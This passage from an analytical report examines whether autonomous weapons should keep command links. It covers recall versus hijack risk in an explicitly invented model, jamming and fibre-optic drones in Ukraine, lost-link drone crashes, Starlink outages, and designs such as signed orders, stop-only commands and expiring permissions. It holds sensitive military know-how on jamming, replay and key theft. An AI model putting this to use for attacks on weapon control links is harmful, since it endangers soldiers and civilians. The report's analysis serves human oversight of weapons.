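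Vignard's concern about knowing whether a weapon has been compromised still applies, but mostly after the flight. A single-use weapon that sends nothing back destroys most of the evidence when it explodes. If it misses, its owners may not know whether wind, a software error or an attack caused the miss, and may launch hundreds more with the same flaw. A one-way transmitter could reduce this problem without letting the weapon receive orders, but it would make the weapon easier to locate.

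The military can also no longer recall the drone for ordinary reasons. In the earlier bus example, the recall took just over four minutes after the bus appeared. A ten-minute flight leaves enough time if the problem arises early, but not if it arises in the last four minutes.

#### A deployment of several months

Now suppose the weapon is an armed underwater vehicle that waits near an enemy coast for six months. On the same assumptions about discovery, a given flaw has a 45 per cent chance of being discovered during the deployment. With ten such flaws, at least one will almost certainly be discovered. The estimate is based on ordinary computers and could be far off for a weapon, whose software fewer people can examine. But the chance is so much higher than for the ten-minute flight that the comparison does not depend on the exact figure.

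Once the flaw is public, an enemy may know how to attack a weapon that its owners can no longer change. A command link would help, but engineers might still not be able to fix the flaw quickly, because they have to test each patch first. Nextgov's *GAO* (2018), a news report on GAO's audit, quotes one reason this is slow: "updating one component of a system can impact other components". If testing took three months, even a connected vehicle would spend half of its deployment with a flaw its owners knew about.

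Sending patches by radio also gives an attacker a way to install malicious code. For a weapon on a long deployment, an order to shut down or return may therefore be more useful than a patch. It needs no new software, and operators can send it on the day they learn of a flaw. Recall and shutdown are better reasons to keep a link than patching, the third of Vignard's remedies.

The ordinary reasons for recall are also more likely to arise over six months. A war may end, a government may change its mind, or friendly ships may move into the area. Horowitz and colleagues give an example with a much shorter mission: Status-6, also called Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed torpedo with a reported top speed of 70 knots. At that speed it would need more than a day and a half to reach New York. This could complicate efforts to end a war, because two governments could agree to stop fighting while the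 torpedo was still on its way.

Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Status-6 could choose its own targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon in the relevant sense, but it illustrates the same dilemma. They warn that if the torpedo can receive instructions from remote operators, it may be more vulnerable to malfunctions and third-party interference.

Aircraft are approaching this kind of endurance too. According to the same paper, uncrewed aircraft had already made 80-hour flights, and the endurance record for an aircraft refuelled in the air was 64 days, set by a small Cessna in 1958. If an armed drone stayed up for even a tenth of that time, the situation on the ground would change many times during its flight. Vignard's argument is therefore weak for a weapon that flies for minutes and strong for one that stays out for weeks.

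### What a link is worth

On April 17, 1999, the crew of an American F-15E fired an AGM-130 missile at a mobile radar in Serbia, using coordinates from the air operations centre. Scharre recounts that the crew could not find the radar in the missile's video. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field several hundred metres away. When the crew reviewed the tape after the flight, they could not positively identify a radar, but the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church was unmistakable.

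The missile had the wrong target even though no enemy had hacked it, and without the link it would have continued towards the church. A military deciding whether to keep such a link has to judge how many cases like this it would need to prevent to justify the risk that an enemy will one day use the link to hijack a weapon.

The following model is an illustration that comes from no published source, and its numbers are invented. It compares two versions of the same weapon, one with a command link and one without. It uses five quantities:

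- *f*, the share of launches that need calling back for reasons other than a hijack through the link
- *r*, the chance that a recall works
- *F*, the harm from each such launch if nobody stops it
- *h*, the chance that an enemy hijacks the weapon through the link
- *H*, the harm from a hijack

Without a link, nobody can stop the launches that go wrong, so the average harm per launch is *f* × *F*. With a link, operators stop some of them but accept the risk of a hijack. The average harm is then (1 − *r*) × *f* × *F* + *h* × *H*. Keeping the link is better when

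*h* × *H* < *r* × *f* × *F*

Suppose that 1 per cent of launches need to be recalled, that recall works 80 per cent of the time, and that a hijack does five times as much harm as an ordinary failure. In 10,000 launches, 100 would need to be recalled and 80 of those recalls would work. Sixteen hijacks would do as much harm as those 80 recalls would prevent, so the break-even value of *h* is 16 in 10,000, or 0.16 per cent. If the chance of a hijack is lower than that, the military should keep the link.

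| Assumption changed | Break-even chance of a hijack |
|---|---|
| None (*f* = 1%, *r* = 80%, *H* = 5*F*) | 0.16%, or 1 launch in 625 |
| Jamming halves the chance that recall works (*r* = 40%) | 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250 |
| The flight is so short that recall rarely works (*r* = 10%) | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 |
| Launches rarely need calling back (*f* = 0.1%) | 0.016%, or 1 in 6,250 |
| A hijack is no worse than an ordinary failure (*H* = *F*) | 0.8%, or 1 in 125 |
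| A hijack is far worse (*H* = 50*F*) | 0.016%, or 1 in 6,250 |

Jamming weakens the case for keeping the link even if it never leads to a hijack. An enemy who can block half of all recalls halves the benefit of the link, while the risk of a hijack may stay the same.

If the need for recall and the chance of a hijack both rise in proportion to time, the length of the mission does not by itself change the answer, because doubling it doubles both sides of the inequality. A longer mission favours keeping the link mainly because operators have more time to notice a problem and act, which raises *r*. It favours disconnection if the attacker gets better at breaking into the link as the mission goes on.

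### What the model leaves out

The model considers only averages, and its most serious omission is the possibility that many weapons fail together. If *h* is 0.1 per cent, a military that launches 1,000 weapons should expect one hijack. That average could come from occasional hijacks of single weapons, or from a one-in-1,000 chance that an enemy with a stolen key takes over the whole fleet. The second case is more dangerous because an army can survive a stray missile but could lose the war if 1,000 of its weapons were hijacked at once.

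Correlated failures also strengthen the case for keeping the link. If a shared software flaw makes every weapon attack the wrong targets, a single order could stop most of a connected fleet, but a disconnected fleet would carry on. Cutting the link therefore prevents one type of mass failure but removes the means of stopping another. The model cannot show which danger is greater.

The model also treats its five quantities as independent, but an enemy will try to jam the link when operators most need it, so *r* may be lowest in the cases where recall matters. The inequality also omits planted code, which affects both versions of the weapon. A link might let operators stop the affected weapon, or let the attacker redirect it.

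A link has other disadvantages that are not in the model. It may reveal the weapon's position, and an enemy may use it to send false stop orders, as Strategic Air Command feared. If *s* is the chance of a false stop and *V* is the harm from each lost attack, the military should add *s* × *V* to the expected harm from keeping the link. For a missile defence battery that protects a city, *V* could be greater than *H*.

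The harm from a hijack is also hard to express as a multiple of other harms. Horowitz and colleagues describe a worst case in which a third party hacks one state's uncrewed nuclear weapons and attacks another state, which then blames the owner. They consider this less likely than other failures, but it would do far more than five times the harm of an ordinary mistake. An ordinary malfunction in a nuclear weapon could also start a war, so *F* would be enormous too.

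No weapon has enough public data to estimate all these values. Battles give some idea of *f*, but not a stable number. The Patriot's friendly-fire rate in 2003 would make *f* about 18 per cent, but the Tornado was lost so quickly that a recall would have had very little chance of working.

Outsiders have even less evidence for estimating *h*. GAO did not identify the weapons it audited or explain how they were vulnerable, because that information is classified, according to Federal Times' *Are Pentagon weapons systems vulnerable to cyberattacks?* The chance of a hijack also depends on whether an enemy who finds a way in would use it. *Out of the Loop Again* cites war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which many players who could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system did so during a crisis. The organisers supplied the attack, so the games tested players' willingness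 to use it but not how likely they were to find one.

A military could measure *r* in exercises and record how often its officers wanted to call off an attack. It has no comparable way to measure *h*, which depends on flaws it has not found and methods its enemies have not yet used.

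## What happens when an enemy, a fault or a supplier cuts the link?

A military that deliberately switches off a weapon's command link can prepare first, for instance by choosing a short flight over an area with no friendly troops. It cannot do so when an enemy jams the link, a part fails, or the company that runs the satellites stops the service. The weapon's behavior then depends on how its designers programmed it to respond to a lost link, and on whether the program works.

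### Jamming in Ukraine

Russian units jam drones in two ways, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper by Kateryna Bondar. Portable jammers protect a valuable vehicle or position within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses the drone in the last seconds of its approach. Larger equipment with its own generators disrupts signals over a much wider area. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who then commanded Ukraine's drone forces, said Ukraine's own jammers also frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones in the same airspace.

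Jamming is a particular threat to small FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Frontline operators told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots usually reach only 30 to 50 per cent. Jamming causes some of these failures, but missions also fail because the signal can lag by two or three seconds, hills and buildings block the radio, moving targets are hard to hit, and pilots make mistakes. The share of missions lost to jamming must therefore be lower than the overall failure rate of 85 to 90 per cent.

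Several Ukrainian companies sell software for last-mile autonomy, in which the drone completes the final approach by itself. With the VGI-9, one of the most widely used versions, the pilot sees on screen how badly jamming is affecting the link. If the jamming gets worse, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it crosses the jammed area. After the drone locks on to a target, the pilot can still make small corrections if the link is working.

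The farther away a drone locks on, the longer the pilot may be without control. Another Ukrainian kit, ZIR, can lock on from one kilometre away. Suppose a drone with this kit locks on at that distance and flies at 100 kilometres an hour towards a vehicle whose jammer has a radius of 300 metres. It reaches the vehicle in 36 seconds, and the pilot has no link for the last 11. If the jammer had a radius of a full kilometre, the drone could still attack, but the pilot would also lose the link for the first 25 seconds, when they might have intervened if an ambulance had pulled up beside the target.

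### Success rates with and without the software

CSIS reports that guidance software for the final approach raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. It also says that units with the software can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

The second comparison adds little to the first, because the number of drones needed per hit follows from the success rate. If each drone hits with probability *p*, a unit needs 1/*p* drones on average for one hit, which is between five and ten at the lower rates and fewer than one and a half at the higher ones.

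These figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes such software, claims a similar rise, from 20 to 80 per cent. The Kyiv Independent reports that he was citing preliminary results from one brigade that uses his products. CSIS also interviewed Azhnyuk, so the two sets of figures may partly reflect the same experience.

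A fair test would send the same pilots against similar targets under the same jamming, with and without the software. Otherwise the gain could partly reflect which crews received the new drones or which targets they attacked. The gain also depends on how skilled the pilot already is. Someone who hits 30 to 50 per cent of the time would improve less than threefold by reaching 70 to 80 per cent. Part of the benefit may come from replacing a pilot's skill, not from resisting jamming. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use these systems in half an hour to a day.

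Reports on how well AI targeting works are mixed. A Ukrainian soldier whose unit had tested it told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did not cope well with vehicles on uneven ground. The military newsletter Trench Art argues that wide adoption of the software has since largely solved the jamming problem. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that drones with machine learning still needed guidance from an operator and generally some communication.

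The software was also rare at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. Its defence ministry claimed a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes for 2026, which suggests growing use. That figure leaves out failed attacks, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

### Fibre-optic cables

Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable to get around jamming are also harder to hijack. Their orders travel through the cable as light, so an attacker cannot insert false ones by radio and would need access to the cable or to the equipment at either end. The operator can still recall the drone, and can keep watching and steering it during the final approach, when jamming often cuts off radio-controlled drones.

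Vitaliy Goncharuk, who runs the company A19Lab and used to chair Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre optics had proved far more effective than AI-based targeting. He said Ukraine's industry concentrated on software for the final approach, while Russia used cable, which was simpler.

The drone cannot fly further than the cable it carries, and extra cable adds weight. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, citing *The Economist*, describes a zone about 20 kilometres wide between the front lines in which drones hunt soldiers. A drone would need at least that much cable to cross it. The cable can also snag or break.

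Ukrainian troops told Business Insider, in a report relayed by UNIAN, that they cut the cable with scissors, knives or their bare hands. One said that everyone in his unit carries scissors for this purpose. Soldiers sometimes cut a cable without knowing whose drone is on the other end. A radio-controlled drone may regain its link when it leaves the jammed area, but a severed cable does not reconnect. If a drone whose cable has been cut has software for the final approach, it could continue the attack with its operator permanently cut off.

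### What drones did after losing contact

Large military drones often have instructions for flying without a link. On August 2, 2010, operators lost contact with a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight. It was supposed to return to its base in Maryland, but according to FlightGlobal (2010), it flew 32 kilometres in the wrong direction and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said it was about 40 miles from the city. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station.

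The Navy blamed a software error that let the Fire Scout depart from its programmed procedure. It restricted flights and wrote a software fix. The fleet had already flown more than 1,000 hours since late 2006, but ordinary flights rarely test instructions that matter only when the link fails. A weapon could likewise pass many tests with a working link and still do the wrong thing the first time it loses that link.

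On September 13, 2009, American operators lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan, and it kept flying towards Tajikistan. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* says that a crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down in a remote area. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* gives more detail, citing a *New York Times* report on leaked Pentagon documents. After repeated attempts to regain control failed, an F-15E fired a missile that destroyed the Reaper's engine. The operator then got the link back at the last minute and steered the drone into a mountainside. The Air Force received no reports of injured civilians.

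Shooting the Reaper down was a substitute for recall that did not depend on the drone's software. But it required a fighter that could find and catch the drone before it crossed the border. Shooting down dozens of small drones flying low over a battlefield would be much harder.

Other drones crashed. In April 2009, during the Afghan war, a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile lost contact with its ground station and did not return to its base. The U.S. Air Force (2009) reported that searchers recovered the wreckage the next day, downwind of the aircraft's last reported position. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM* describes a similar loss in September 2017. The satellite link had failed, but investigators had too little evidence to say why.

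Russia may have had to destroy one of its own drones for the same reason. Footage that appeared on October 5, 2024 showed a Russian fighter shooting down an S-70 Okhotnik, an uncrewed Russian aircraft that weighs more than 20 tonnes. According to Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, Russian news channels quoted unnamed defence officials as saying that the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and its escort had shot it down for safety. Photographs of the wreckage showed munitions, which suggests a combat mission.

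BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* reports that analysts thought the Russians had most likely lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. Neither government had commented officially. If the Russian fighter pilot shot the drone down to keep it out of enemy hands, the attempt only partly succeeded, because the wreckage fell on ground that Ukraine controlled.

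There is even less evidence about the case of a US Navy MQ-4C Triton, a surveillance drone that costs about $238 million. On April 9, 2026, it was returning to Italy from a patrol over the Persian Gulf when its transponder signalled a lost link. According to The Aviationist's *MQ-4 Triton Disappears over Persian Gulf after Squawking Comms Link Loss* (2026), it descended from 52,000 to 9,500 feet in just under 15 minutes, then disappeared from flight-tracking websites. It had reportedly switched to the general emergency code before it disappeared.

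*Navy MQ-4C Triton Surveillance Drone Crash In The Middle East Finally Confirmed* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the Navy confirmed the crash five days later but gave no cause and withheld the location. In Responsible Statecraft's *$240 million drone vanishes into thin air*, Joe Buccino, a former communications director at US Central Command, wrote that the drone had probably lost contact with its ground station. He argued that if Iran had sent it false signals, it would probably have flown in the wrong direction and landed safely.

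Buccino's explanation is not an official finding, and a lost link would not by itself explain the crash, since the Reaper in 2009 kept flying without its link. A single equipment fault, such as a loss of power, could have both cut the Triton's link and brought it down. An equipment failure is more likely than outside interference, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Confirms MQ-4C Triton Crash* (2026).

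None of these drones is known to have attacked anyone after losing contact. But the Reaper and the Predators were not autonomous weapons, and a person had to fire their missiles. The accidents are good evidence that a link can fail without enemy action and that the backup instructions can fail too, but we can infer little from them about how safely a weapon would behave if its software could also choose targets.

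### When the supplier cuts the link

In August 2025 a global Starlink outage cut operators off from two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats, which drifted off the California coast for almost an hour during a test. Jeans (2026) found the incident in internal Navy documents and described it in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX*. In tests that April, Starlink could not carry enough data when operators tried to control several boats and flying drones at once. In its report on those tests, the Navy also faulted radios and a network system from two other companies.

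Ukraine had a much larger outage on the evening of July 24, 2025, when Robert Brovdi, the commander of its drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down along the entire front. He later said that crews had flown combat missions without video and used attack drones for reconnaissance, according to The Standard's *Ukraine says Starlinks global outage hit its military communications*. *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) reports that the outage lasted about two and a half hours. A Starlink vice president blamed a software failure in the company's core network. Service failed along the whole front again that September and began to recover after 34 minutes, according to The Insider's *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations for second time*.

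The three outages lasted roughly four hours in total. If a recall order were equally likely at any hour of the year, the chance of it falling during one of them would be about one in 2,200. On that estimate, supplier outages would block far fewer recalls than jamming does, but an outage can affect every weapon on the network at once. In the earlier example, 50 drones with four missiles each finished all 200 wrong attacks in 40 minutes, so the July outage would have lasted long enough to prevent any recall.

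A supplier can also cut the link on purpose. According to Jeans, Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had unexpectedly switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops as they tried to retake territory. Sidharth Kaushal, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025), said that Starlink antennas help operators steer sea drones and classify targets by video. Losing the service could therefore keep an operator from recognising a mistake and from stopping the attack.

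SpaceX blocked Russian use of Starlink in early 2026, partly to stop drones that carried its terminals. Russian troops had obtained terminals through third countries and, by the end of 2025, had mounted some on drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the lines, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Insider reports strikes as deep as 250 kilometres and says the satellite link let pilots control the drones in real time despite jamming. The fibre-optic cables used at the front were too short to reach that far.

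SpaceX first set a speed limit for Starlink terminals in Ukraine. Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026) gives the limit as 90 kilometres an hour, while Tech Newsday's *Ukraine says Starlink curbs have slowed Russian drone attacks* cites a Ukrainian military website that put it at 75. Either limit affects terminals on fast drones but not those in trenches. Ukraine and SpaceX then introduced a list of registered terminals and disconnected the rest.

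Both governments had reasons to misstate the effect. Ukraine's strategic communications centre claimed that Russian assaults had stopped, as quoted in The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* (2026). Two weeks into the cut-off, Russia's defence ministry said its drone operations were as intense and effective as before, a claim that angered pro-Russian war bloggers, according to blue News (2026).

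After February 4, Rubikon, an elite Russian drone unit, stopped naming the places it hit deep behind the front, according to an Institute for the Study of War assessment reported in Euromaidan Press' *SpaceX’s Starlink block is already disrupting Russia’s elite drone unit as predicted*. This is some indirect evidence that the unit lost range, though it may have had other reasons to hide the locations.

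Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Jeans that the benefits of Starlink's wide coverage outweigh its vulnerabilities. That may be reasonable for a reconnaissance drone or an unarmed boat that drifts harmlessly during an outage. But if an autonomous weapon keeps attacking during an outage, relying on Starlink means that its owners' ability to stop it depends partly on a company's software and business decisions.

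### Why jamming encourages autonomy

Jamming defeats any drone that turns back or crashes when it loses its link. A commander whose drones keep failing this way has a strong reason to buy ones that can continue an attack without a link. The Fourth Law's module for the final approach costs about $50 to $100. If a drone costs $500, eight or nine ordinary drones for one target would cost $4,000 to $4,500, while one or two with a $100 module would cost $600 to $1,200. Even if makers exaggerate the software's success rate, the module could easily pay for itself.

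With such a module, a person still chooses the target. But the defender can respond by jamming a larger area, so the drone has to lock on from further away. CSIS found that the range of target recognition had increased from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in ideal conditions. If jamming reaches beyond the distance at which a pilot can recognise a target on video, nobody can confirm the target before the link fails. The attacker can then give up, find a better link, or let the software choose.

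Some manufacturers are already preparing for drones to carry on attacking without a link. The company behind ZIR uses autopilot software that lets a drone receive its mission before take-off, then search a set area and attack targets there without communication. The Fourth Law has a five-step plan that ends in fully autonomous flight from take-off to landing. It hopes that pilots will eventually only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map, and that the drone would then attack and return in radio silence. CSIS stressed in 2025 that these were goals and that people in the Ukrainian forces still decided whether to attack.

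Jamming can save people from a drone that needs its pilot. If the drone can finish the attack alone, jamming may make things worse, because the people are still in danger and the pilot can no longer call off the attack. The defender may have only seconds to decide and no way to tell which kind of drone is approaching. The attacker's own jammers can block a stop order just as effectively.

Militaries can counter jamming without making weapons autonomous. Skydio, an American manufacturer, sent Ukraine a reconnaissance drone whose radio used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming often disrupted it. Skydio's engineers visited the country more than 30 times and developed a model that resists jamming better and can navigate without satellites. Fibre-optic cables can also keep a person in control. After the Starlink outage in July 2025, Brovdi called for more varied means of communication. A backup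 link costs money and gives an attacker another possible way in, but it can let operators stop a weapon when the main link fails.

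## Which designs lie between full connection and full disconnection?

A weapon can keep its command link without obeying every order it receives. Designers can limit which orders it accepts after launch, who may send them and how long a permission to attack lasts. They can also decide beforehand what the weapon does when the link goes silent. Each limit prevents some failures, but an enemy who knows about it can often exploit it.

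### Proving that an order is genuine

To authenticate an order, the control station feeds the order and a secret key into a mathematical function, which produces a short code. The weapon, which holds the same key, repeats the calculation and rejects the order if its result differs from the code it received. An attacker who changes one digit of a target's coordinates needs a new code and cannot calculate it without the key. Guessing won't work either, because a 128-bit code has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

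Authentication alone does not prevent a replay, in which an attacker records a genuine order and retransmits it later. Suppose an operator orders a drone to attack a crossroads in the morning, and friendly troops reach it by noon. A replay of the morning's order could then cause friendly fire, because its authentication code is still valid. The usual remedy is to number the orders and have the weapon reject any order whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted. But if jamming blocked the original order, the weapon has not yet received that number and might accept the replay hours later. Orders therefore also need an expiry time, and the weapon needs a clock that a false satellite signal cannot reset.

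A drone can revert to old orders even without an attacker. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, describe a pilot who re-sent a drone's list of route points, which triggered errors, and then uploaded a second mission. While following the second mission, the drone suddenly began behaving as if it were flying the first, because the failed uploads were still in its memory. A weapon with this fault could return to a target after its operators had called off the attack.

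An enemy who captures a weapon may be able to read its keys. If 50 drones share one key, an enemy who reads it from a wreck can command the other 49. Giving each drone its own key prevents this, but operators then need 50 separately coded messages to stop the fleet.

Digital signatures avoid this problem. The station signs an order with a private key that never leaves it, while each weapon holds only a public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. One signed order can stop all 50 drones, and a captured drone contains nothing that would help an enemy forge an order. Signatures take more computation and make the message longer. Anyone who steals the private key can also command every weapon.

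Flaws elsewhere in a weapon's software can expose its keys too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes hackers who got into an ordinary quadcopter through its video camera. They overwrote the encryption keys for its command link and flew it to their own base. They didn't need to break the encryption, because the camera software had access to the keys.

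### Getting an order through jamming

An attacker can always jam the radio or overwhelm the receiver with messages, even if every message fails the authentication check. Designers can make jamming more difficult, but Cofer, Gacek and colleagues conclude in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that no design can guarantee that an uncrewed aircraft will receive its operators' orders.

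One design has the radio hop between frequencies in a sequence that only the station and the weapon know. Suppose there are 100 channels and the enemy has enough power to block five at a time. Each transmission then has a 5 per cent chance of landing on a blocked channel. If the station sends a stop order on three separate hops, the chance that all three are blocked is 1 in 8,000. A more powerful jammer may still block all 100 channels.

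Stop orders are also easier to get through than video because they are so short. How well a receiver can pick a signal out of noise depends largely on the energy in each bit. A video link might carry a million bits per second, while a stop order might need only 100 bits per second. With the same transmitter power, each bit of the stop order has 10,000 times as much energy, so in principle the jammer needs about 10,000 times as much power to block it. Operators could therefore lose the video and still stop the weapon, although they would have less information when deciding whether to do so.

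A shorter link is also harder to jam. Scharre mentions using controllers in nearby aircraft instead of distant ones. In open air, signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so a signal from a controller five kilometres from the weapon arrives 16 times stronger than one from an equally powerful jammer 20 kilometres away. But the controller has to fly closer to the enemy, and its advantage shrinks as the weapon approaches a target that has its own jammer. A fibre-optic cable avoids radio jamming altogether, but only as far as the cable reaches.

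### Stop-only commands

A weapon with a stop-only command accepts only one order after launch, which is to end its attack. Because no remote command can change its route or target, an attacker who breaks into the link can stop the attack but cannot redirect the weapon at anyone else.

The explosives that controllers can set off by radio on test missiles work this way. Frankel proposed a similar system for operational nuclear missiles. He called the controls "destructive action links", after the permissive action links that prevent people without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. Sensors would detect an unauthorised launch and alert a control centre, where officials would decide whether to abort it. The centre would then send the destruct signal and keep other countries informed in real time, because a country that sees a missile coming might otherwise retaliate before it learns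 that the launch was a mistake.

Danks argues that an off button would give the enemy a way to disable an autonomous weapon, and Strategic Air Command made the same argument about nuclear missiles. But a false stop usually wastes a weapon, while a false order to attack may kill friendly troops. In the earlier example of 50 drones with four missiles each, an enemy who stole a stop-only key could prevent 200 attacks, but one who stole full control could direct those attacks at the drones' owners.

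That reply fails if lives depend on the attack. Soldiers about to be overrun may die if an enemy switches off the drones coming to help them, and an enemy with a stolen stop key would probably save it for such a moment. A military can limit the harm from a stolen key by giving each batch of weapons a different one. For an air defence weapon, it could allow only people at the battery to use the stop control.

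Designers can also let more people stop a weapon than steer it. The Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot, uses a protocol that gives each ground station a level of control. One station might operate only the camera, while another can change the route. Cofer and colleagues used mathematical tools to check that the helicopter would not act on orders from a station whose level was too low. A weapon could have a stop-only level, which commanders could give to troops near the target. But handing out more stop keys would give an enemy more chances to steal one.

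A stop-only receiver still has to interpret data from outside. DARPA's *HACMS*, an account of the agency's programme on secure software, attributes a significant fraction of successful hacks to errors in software that does this. A receiver that accepts only a single fixed-length message leaves less room for such errors than one that uses MAVLink, a protocol common in drones that defines more than 300 commands.

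The main operational drawback is that nobody can choose where a stopped weapon comes down. In 1999, the F-15E officer steered a missile away from a church when the missile was three seconds, or about half a mile, from impact. With only a destruct command, the officer would have had to blow it up at that point, and burning debris would have continued towards the church.

### What the weapon does when the link goes silent

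Any link can fail, so designers also need a lost-link rule. Cofer and colleagues made it a formal requirement that their aircraft carry out its "no-communication behavior" if the link fails. Engineers can verify that an aircraft does this, but commanders still have to decide what the behaviour should be.

| Rule | What it limits | What it costs | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Unsupervised attacks by a reusable weapon | The mission, and enough fuel to get back | Jam the link to send the weapon home, or mislead it on the way with false navigation signals |
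| Circle | Missions lost to a brief interruption | Fuel and time in a dangerous place | Keep jamming until the weapon runs out of fuel or someone shoots it down |
| Continue | The enemy's ability to stop an attack by jamming | Recall | Deceive the weapon first, then jam the link so that operators cannot intervene |
| Disarm | Explosions and further attacks | The attack, and possibly an intact weapon | Jam the link and recover the weapon for study |
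| Self-destruct | Further attacks and the capture of working parts | The weapon, even after a harmless fault | Jam the link when the weapon is above people or friendly forces |

The hardest choice is whether weapons should continue or stop when they lose their link. Suppose a military launches 100 weapons, two of which are heading for the wrong target, and the enemy jams 80 of the links. If the jammed weapons stop, the enemy has prevented 80 attacks. If they continue, the jamming prevents none, but on average 1.6 of the jammed weapons will attack the wrong target and nobody will be able to recall them. Commanders have to weigh roughly 78 attacks that should go ahead against one or two that should not.

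A rule can also depend on what the weapon was doing when it lost contact. A drone might finish an attack that a person has already approved but select no new targets. It would then circle for a few minutes and fly home. This preserves the advantage of last-mile autonomy. An enemy could still protect its vehicles by jamming the drone before a person approves an attack on them.

Complicated rules are harder to test. To catch errors like the one that sent the Fire Scout towards Washington in 2010, a test programme can cut the link at every stage of a mission, including during the final approach and while the weapon is switching between rules.

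### Permissions that expire

A weapon can be designed to require regular permission to keep attacking. The station sends an authenticated renewal at fixed intervals, and the weapon stops attacking if its latest permission runs out. Operators can therefore stop it by withholding renewals. Jamming cannot block this kind of recall, because the weapon does not need to receive a stop order.

Suppose each permission lasts five minutes and the station sends a renewal every minute. The weapon keeps its permission unless five renewals in a row fail to arrive. If each renewal has an independent 90 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that any given five in a row all fail is 1 in 100,000. When operators decide to stop the weapon, the last renewal is less than a minute old, so it may continue attacking for another four to five minutes.

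How long each permission lasts determines how much damage a faulty fleet can do. In the earlier example, each of 50 faulty drones makes a wrong attack every ten minutes until it has used its four missiles. Suppose the enemy is jamming stop orders, and the operators realise what is happening after 12 minutes and stop renewing the permission.

| Length of permission | Latest time the drones stop | Wrong attacks |
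|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Minute 17 | 50 |
| 15 minutes | Minute 27 | 100 |
| 30 minutes | Minute 42 | 200 |

With a 30-minute permission, the drones run out of missiles before it expires. A shorter permission stops them earlier but makes jamming more effective. If the permission lasts five minutes, an enemy only has to block the link for that long to end the attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses five kilometres of jamming in three minutes, so a five-minute permission would last through the crossing, but a two-minute one would expire on the way.

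An enemy who has stolen the keys could keep renewing permission after the operators have stopped. Renewals therefore need numbers and expiry times like any other order, and the weapon must measure the interval with its own timer. If the station's computer sends renewals automatically, a drone can keep its permission while its operator is asleep, dead or locked out of the system. But if a person has to press a button every minute, they may start pressing it out of habit, without checking the weapon.

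### Limits fixed before launch

Commanders can set some limits that need no link. According to CNAS, the American military has restricted its autonomous weapons to particular classes of target and to a set search area and duration. The CAPTOR mine, for instance, ignored surface ships.

Such limits matter most when people cannot practically supervise a weapon. The CBU-105, an American bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions that each search for an armoured vehicle, typically within an area of 1,500 by 500 feet. They attack within seconds of release. CNAS calculates that putting a person in control of each munition would take 40 operators. The practical way to protect friendly vehicles is to keep them out of that area.

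A false satellite signal or an intruder can defeat limits that exist only in software, but physical limits are harder to defeat. A drone with fuel for 20 minutes at 100 kilometres an hour cannot fly more than about 33 kilometres in still air, whatever its software does. If each drone in the fleet of 50 carried one missile instead of four, the fleet could make at most 50 wrong attacks instead of 200.

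Fuel limits the whole flight, however, not just the search. LOCAAS had more fuel left on arrival when its targets were closer, so it could search a larger area. A commander who wanted the same search area every time would have had to load less fuel for a nearby target or set a separate timer.

Tight limits prevent a weapon from attacking some real targets. They are also predictable, so an enemy who learns them can move vehicles just outside the search area, hide until the time is up, or use decoys to draw the weapon's only missile. A decoy that costs less than the missile may be worth using even if it protects nothing important.

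### A separate safety controller

Most of these limits fail if an intruder can rewrite the software that enforces them. One defence is to enforce the limits on a second, much simpler computer that the main software cannot override. This safety controller would check the time, position and permission, and would have its own connection to the part that arms or releases the weapon. The main computer could request an attack, but the weapon would not fire unless these checks passed.

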